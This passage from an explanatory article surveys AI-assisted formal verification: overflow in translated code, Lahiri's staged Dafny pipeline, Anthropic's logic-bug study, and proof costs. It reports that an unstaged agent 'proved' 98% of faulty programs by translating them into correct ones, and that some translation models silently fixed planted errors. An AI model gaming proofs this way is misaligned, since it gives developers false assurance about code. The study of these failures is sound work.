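The word `int` means different things in the two languages. In Dafny, an `int` can be as large as necessary. In Java, the largest `int` is 2,147,483,647, and a sum that exceeds it wraps around to the negative numbers. If the shop has already refunded one dollar and the customer now requests 2,147,483,647 cents, the Java program computes:

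100 + 2,147,483,647 − 2³² = −2,147,483,549

That is less than any amount the customer could have paid, so the function allows a refund of more than 21 million dollars.

A faithful translation would give the Dafny numbers the same limits as Java's. Dafny would then reject the addition because the result might exceed them. The developer could rewrite the comparison as `request <= paid - refunded`, which cannot overflow when all three amounts are non-negative.

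Published tests suggest that such mistakes are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite SysMoBench, which asked Claude for a TLA+ model of Etcd, a database that keeps several servers in agreement using a method called Raft. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In a model of ZooKeeper, a similar system, a server that changed its vote was counted for both candidates, because the model kept the old vote, whereas the real program overwrites it. Nearly 100% of the specifications written by leading language models had correct syntax, but only around 46% conformed to the code.

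A translator can also repair a mistake that the proof was supposed to expose. The benchmark FaithformBench deliberately includes false steps, such as going from 3^x = 5 to 3^(x+2) = 51, although 9 × 5 is 45. One model specialised in such translations declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false conclusion could be proved from an impossible assumption. According to Tolmach and Klaus, every specialised model in that test silently corrected mistakes, and the models best at formalising correct statements did so most.

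### Comparing the model with the code

Of the remedies Tolmach and Klaus suggest, differential fuzzing takes the least effort. A program runs the original and the translation on the same generated inputs and reports any difference. Whether this exposes the overflow in the Java function depends on the range of the inputs. About half the tests expose it if the refunded and requested amounts are drawn from all non-negative Java integers, but none do if the amounts are limited to a realistic maximum of 1,000 dollars.

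Keagan McClelland, an independent engineer, uses this method in btc-verified, a project to formalise parts of the Bitcoin protocol in Lean. *Bitcoin’s 21 Million Limit Doesn’t Enforce Itself* reports that by October 2026 he had compared his version with the real Bitcoin software 100,000 times without finding a difference. He needed this kind of comparison because his original model contained a reasonable but wrong assumption about Bitcoin's behaviour.

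If 100,000 independent random tests find no difference, the true rate of differences is probably below 3 in 100,000 for inputs like the ones tested, but an attacker would choose other inputs. In 2018 Bitcoin's developers found a bug that could have let a miner create extra coins by spending the same money twice in one transaction. A fuzzer is unlikely to produce such a transaction unless someone has programmed it to repeat inputs within a transaction. McClelland's tests also covered only some of the rules for transactions.

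Tolmach and Klaus prefer to translate the code with an ordinary program based on a precise definition of the source language. If the program's rule for Java's addition is wrong, a developer can fix every translation that uses it by correcting the rule once. A language model might translate addition correctly in one function and incorrectly in the next. Developers could also prove the translator correct, as CompCert's developers did for their compiler, but that is a large project for each new language.

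Theorem has tried a middle way, in which a model translates the code but has to prove each translation correct. Theorem's *lf-lean* presents rocq-dove, a tool that reads Rocq source and generates a theorem that any valid Lean translation must satisfy. The model then supplies both the translation and a proof of the theorem. For the shop's function, such a theorem would state that the Java and Dafny versions return the same answer for all inputs, and the proof would fail on large numbers. Rocq programs already have an exact meaning in logic, but to do the same for Java, somebody would first have to define in logic what Java programs and their libraries do.

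Even an expert team can end up with a gap between the proof and the program. Anthropic and several partners built FlashProve, a prototype that gives cryptographic evidence that a particular language model produced a particular reply. They proved the method sound in Lean, then wrote a slow program in Lean and a fast one in C++ to check the evidence. The two programs agreed on every test, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team doesn't promise that its paper, Lean protocol and running code match. A person has to read the Lean statements to check.

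### Keeping the translator from aiming at the proof

An agent that translates a program and proves the translation correct in one session can succeed by translating a faulty program into a correct one. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, measured how often this happens. He gave an agent 103 correct Python programs and 103 faulty versions, each with a formal property that the faulty version violates. The agent could write Dafny and run the verifier. It "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the faulty ones, so its proofs gave no indication of which programs were correct.

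Lahiri's own design divides the work into stages:

1. A model writes down what the documentation implies about the program's inputs and the libraries it calls.
2. It translates the Python program into Dafny.
3. It translates the property into Dafny.
4. An agent searches for a proof, which Dafny checks.

The translation stages are "goal-blind", so the model doesn't tailor the translation to a particular proof. Further checks stop the agent in stage 4 from changing the translated program to make the proof easier. A planned fifth stage would explain the proof in terms of the original program, but the study doesn't include it.

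One of his examples is a function that adds 1 to every number in a list and then takes the average. The property is that the result equals the ordinary average plus 1:

sum(x + 1 for x in l) / len(l) = sum(l) / len(l) + 1

This is true in Dafny's exact arithmetic for any list that isn't empty. Lahiri restricts the Python program to exact fractions too, which is necessary because Python's usual decimal numbers keep only about 16 digits. For the list [10¹⁶, −10¹⁶], adding 1 changes neither number, so the function returns 0 instead of the required 1. Using the proof without the restriction would repeat the shop's overflow problem in a milder form.

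When the system can't prove a property of a program, the agent must find an input and prove that the property is false for it, because a failed proof doesn't show that the code is wrong. For example, if a developer had written `(sum(l) + 1) / len(l)`, the agent could use the list [0, 0]. The faulty function returns 1/2, the property requires 1, and Dafny confirms the difference. The developer can then check this by running the Python function on [0, 0].

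For comparison, Lahiri asked a language model to judge each program directly, without a proof. Converted from his percentages, the results for the 206 programs are roughly:

| Method | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged translation with Dafny | 118 | 10 | 78 |
| Language model as judge | 148 | 58 | 0 |
| Agent with Dafny, no stages | 101 | 101 | 4 |

The judge was right more often in total than the staged system but also wrong almost six times as often, partly because it had to answer every time while the staged system could decline. A judge allowed to say "I don't know" would probably do better than 72% on the cases it answered, so the comparison with the unstaged agent is more convincing. Both the staged system and the unstaged agent used Dafny, but only the staged system could tell the good programs from the bad.

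Lahiri also tried CBMC, a tool that checks C programs up to a limited number of loop iterations. CBMC found a counterexample for 63% of the faulty programs, compared with 46% for Dafny, and about nine in ten of CBMC's reports were right.

Most of the wrong verdicts came from stage 1, where the model misidentified the inputs the function was meant to handle. These errors particularly affect bug reports. On Lahiri's figures, Dafny also "refuted" about 6% of the correct programs. Half of the programs in the study were faulty. If only one in ten of a company's programs were faulty, more than half of the refutations would be false alarms. Running the reported input wouldn't show whether a refutation was a false alarm, because the function does fail on that input. Someone would have to know whether the input can occur.

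The programs had a median length of seven lines, and the properties came from an earlier benchmark, with the bad ones filtered out. Lahiri does not claim to guarantee the steps from the Python source to the verdict. He hopes for a system that is right in 99.99% of cases, but at present one verdict in 13 is wrong.

### Finding the rule that the code should obey

All these methods need a property to prove, but for old code that property may be unwritten, and the person who knew it may have left the company. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that violate such unwritten rules, usually without causing a crash. The December study tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could find 21 known bugs of this kind in older versions of four projects. Nine of the bugs were in the database SQLite.

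One method was the informal correctness proof, in which the model argues that the code obeys its rules but no proof assistant checks the argument. A bug counted as found if the model submitted an input on which the faulty version and the repaired version gave different results. In one round, the model had to infer the rule from the source code. In the other, the researchers supplied it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* gives the results:

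| Method | Bugs found, rule inferred | Bugs found, rule given |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution guided by the model | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing assisted by the model | 0 | 1 |

(Symbolic execution runs code with placeholders instead of values, as Astrogator does. In that trial, the model spotted 13 bugs while reading the source, but the tool confirmed only two.)

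Knowing the rule raised the score for informal proofs from 8 to 21, which strongly supports the view that the specification is now the harder part. But the increase probably overstates how much a written rule would help a maintainer, because the researchers supplied the exact rule that the bug violated. A project the size of SQLite has many rules, so being told which one to examine is a large hint.

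The results without the rule also show that an unchecked argument guarantees little. The model tried to argue that code containing 21 bugs was correct, three times for each bug, and missed 13 of them.

Some of the successes may have come from memory. When the researchers asked the models about the bugs without showing any code, Opus 5 and later models recalled between eight and all ten of the bugs disclosed up to 2024, and at most one of the later ones. No model recognised the same nine bugs. In a code review without the rule, the newest model, Mythos 5.2, found five of these nine and Opus 4.5 found one, so memory doesn't explain all of the improvement.

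The researchers then applied informal proofs to current software and found more than 100 bugs in the Linux eBPF verifier, which decides whether a program can run safely inside the operating system's core, and several dozen in the Rust compiler's checks. People assume both of these verifiers are correct when they argue that other software is safe.

A model can infer a plausible rule that is wrong. In an earlier project, described in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent read the names, comments and documentation in more than 100 Python packages, infer properties that the code should have, and test them on random inputs. The agent found that a NumPy function sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that has only positive ones, and NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix. But only 56% of the 50 bug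 reports that the researchers reviewed were valid.

The agent reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter returned a date that wasn't a Sunday for some years in the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the calendars differ. A prover given the rule "Easter is a Sunday" would have rejected this function, and an agent told to repair it until the proof succeeded would have broken it. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code relies on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is right.

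### What a proof costs to make and to keep

seL4 took 20 person-years, or about two lines of C per working day. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, and says so little software is verified because proofs take this much work. At those rates, a shop would never have considered verifying its refund function.

Inc. Russia reports that Chuyue Sun, who earlier proposed the Clover system, and her colleagues verified the protocol of the messaging service Signal in half a day for less than $500. A similar task had taken three specialists five months. The comparison somewhat favors the newer project, since a later team can learn from the first team's choices about what to prove. Sun has since joined &Truth, a start-up with $70 million in funding that wants to automate such work. In an article by Metz in *Cyber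 Defence*, co-founder Clark Barrett of Stanford compares this effort with the recent successes of AI in mathematics. Metz adds that software is much messier than mathematics and that somebody must write the specifications first.

A finished proof also needs maintenance. *formal verification goes mainstream 2026* describes proofs as brittle because a small code change can require a lot of new proof work, and in many companies the code changes every day. A proof can also fail when the code hasn't changed, as with the solver updates that de Moura complained about. The shop could keep the old version, but then it would miss corrections to the verifier, and the Lean bugs of summer 2026 showed why those matter. Proofs about machine code are probably the most fragile, since a new compiler version can rearrange a program's instructions even when its source hasn't changed.

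If a model can repair a proof overnight, much of this becomes a matter of computing time. Claude wrote new proofs for the libraries it had corrected, and Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of proofs to lower the cost further. When a repair fails, developers still need to know before releasing the change whether the new code is wrong or the agent only missed a lemma. An input that violates the specification, as in Lahiri's refutations, would show that the code is wrong, but a timeout could mean either.

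In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. Cheaper proofs would make verification affordable for much more software, and the growing amount of AI-written code would increase demand for it, because he would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it. He thought it wouldn't matter if the model invented nonsense, because getting an invalid proof past the checker was virtually impossible. The kernel bugs later found in Lean show that he was too confident, though people and models had to search for them. He also expected the difficulty to move to the specification.

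The forecast has held up well on cost, but the evidence for mainstream use is weaker and consists largely of investment and pilot projects. Harmonic, a competitor of &Truth, has raised $295 million, and chip makers including Nvidia are testing its agent. Apple has verified a cryptographic library, but its engineers are cautious about updating the library because the audits take so long, according to Inc. Russia.

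Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, objects that a proof can't protect a system from failing hardware or from its users' mistakes. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found further faults in the verified code. Wilson has a commercial interest in testing, but CompCert's unverified front end and lean-zip's parser had similar faults. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft and both worked on seL4, are more worried about specifications. They warn that developers who have AI write the specifications too may feel safer than they are.
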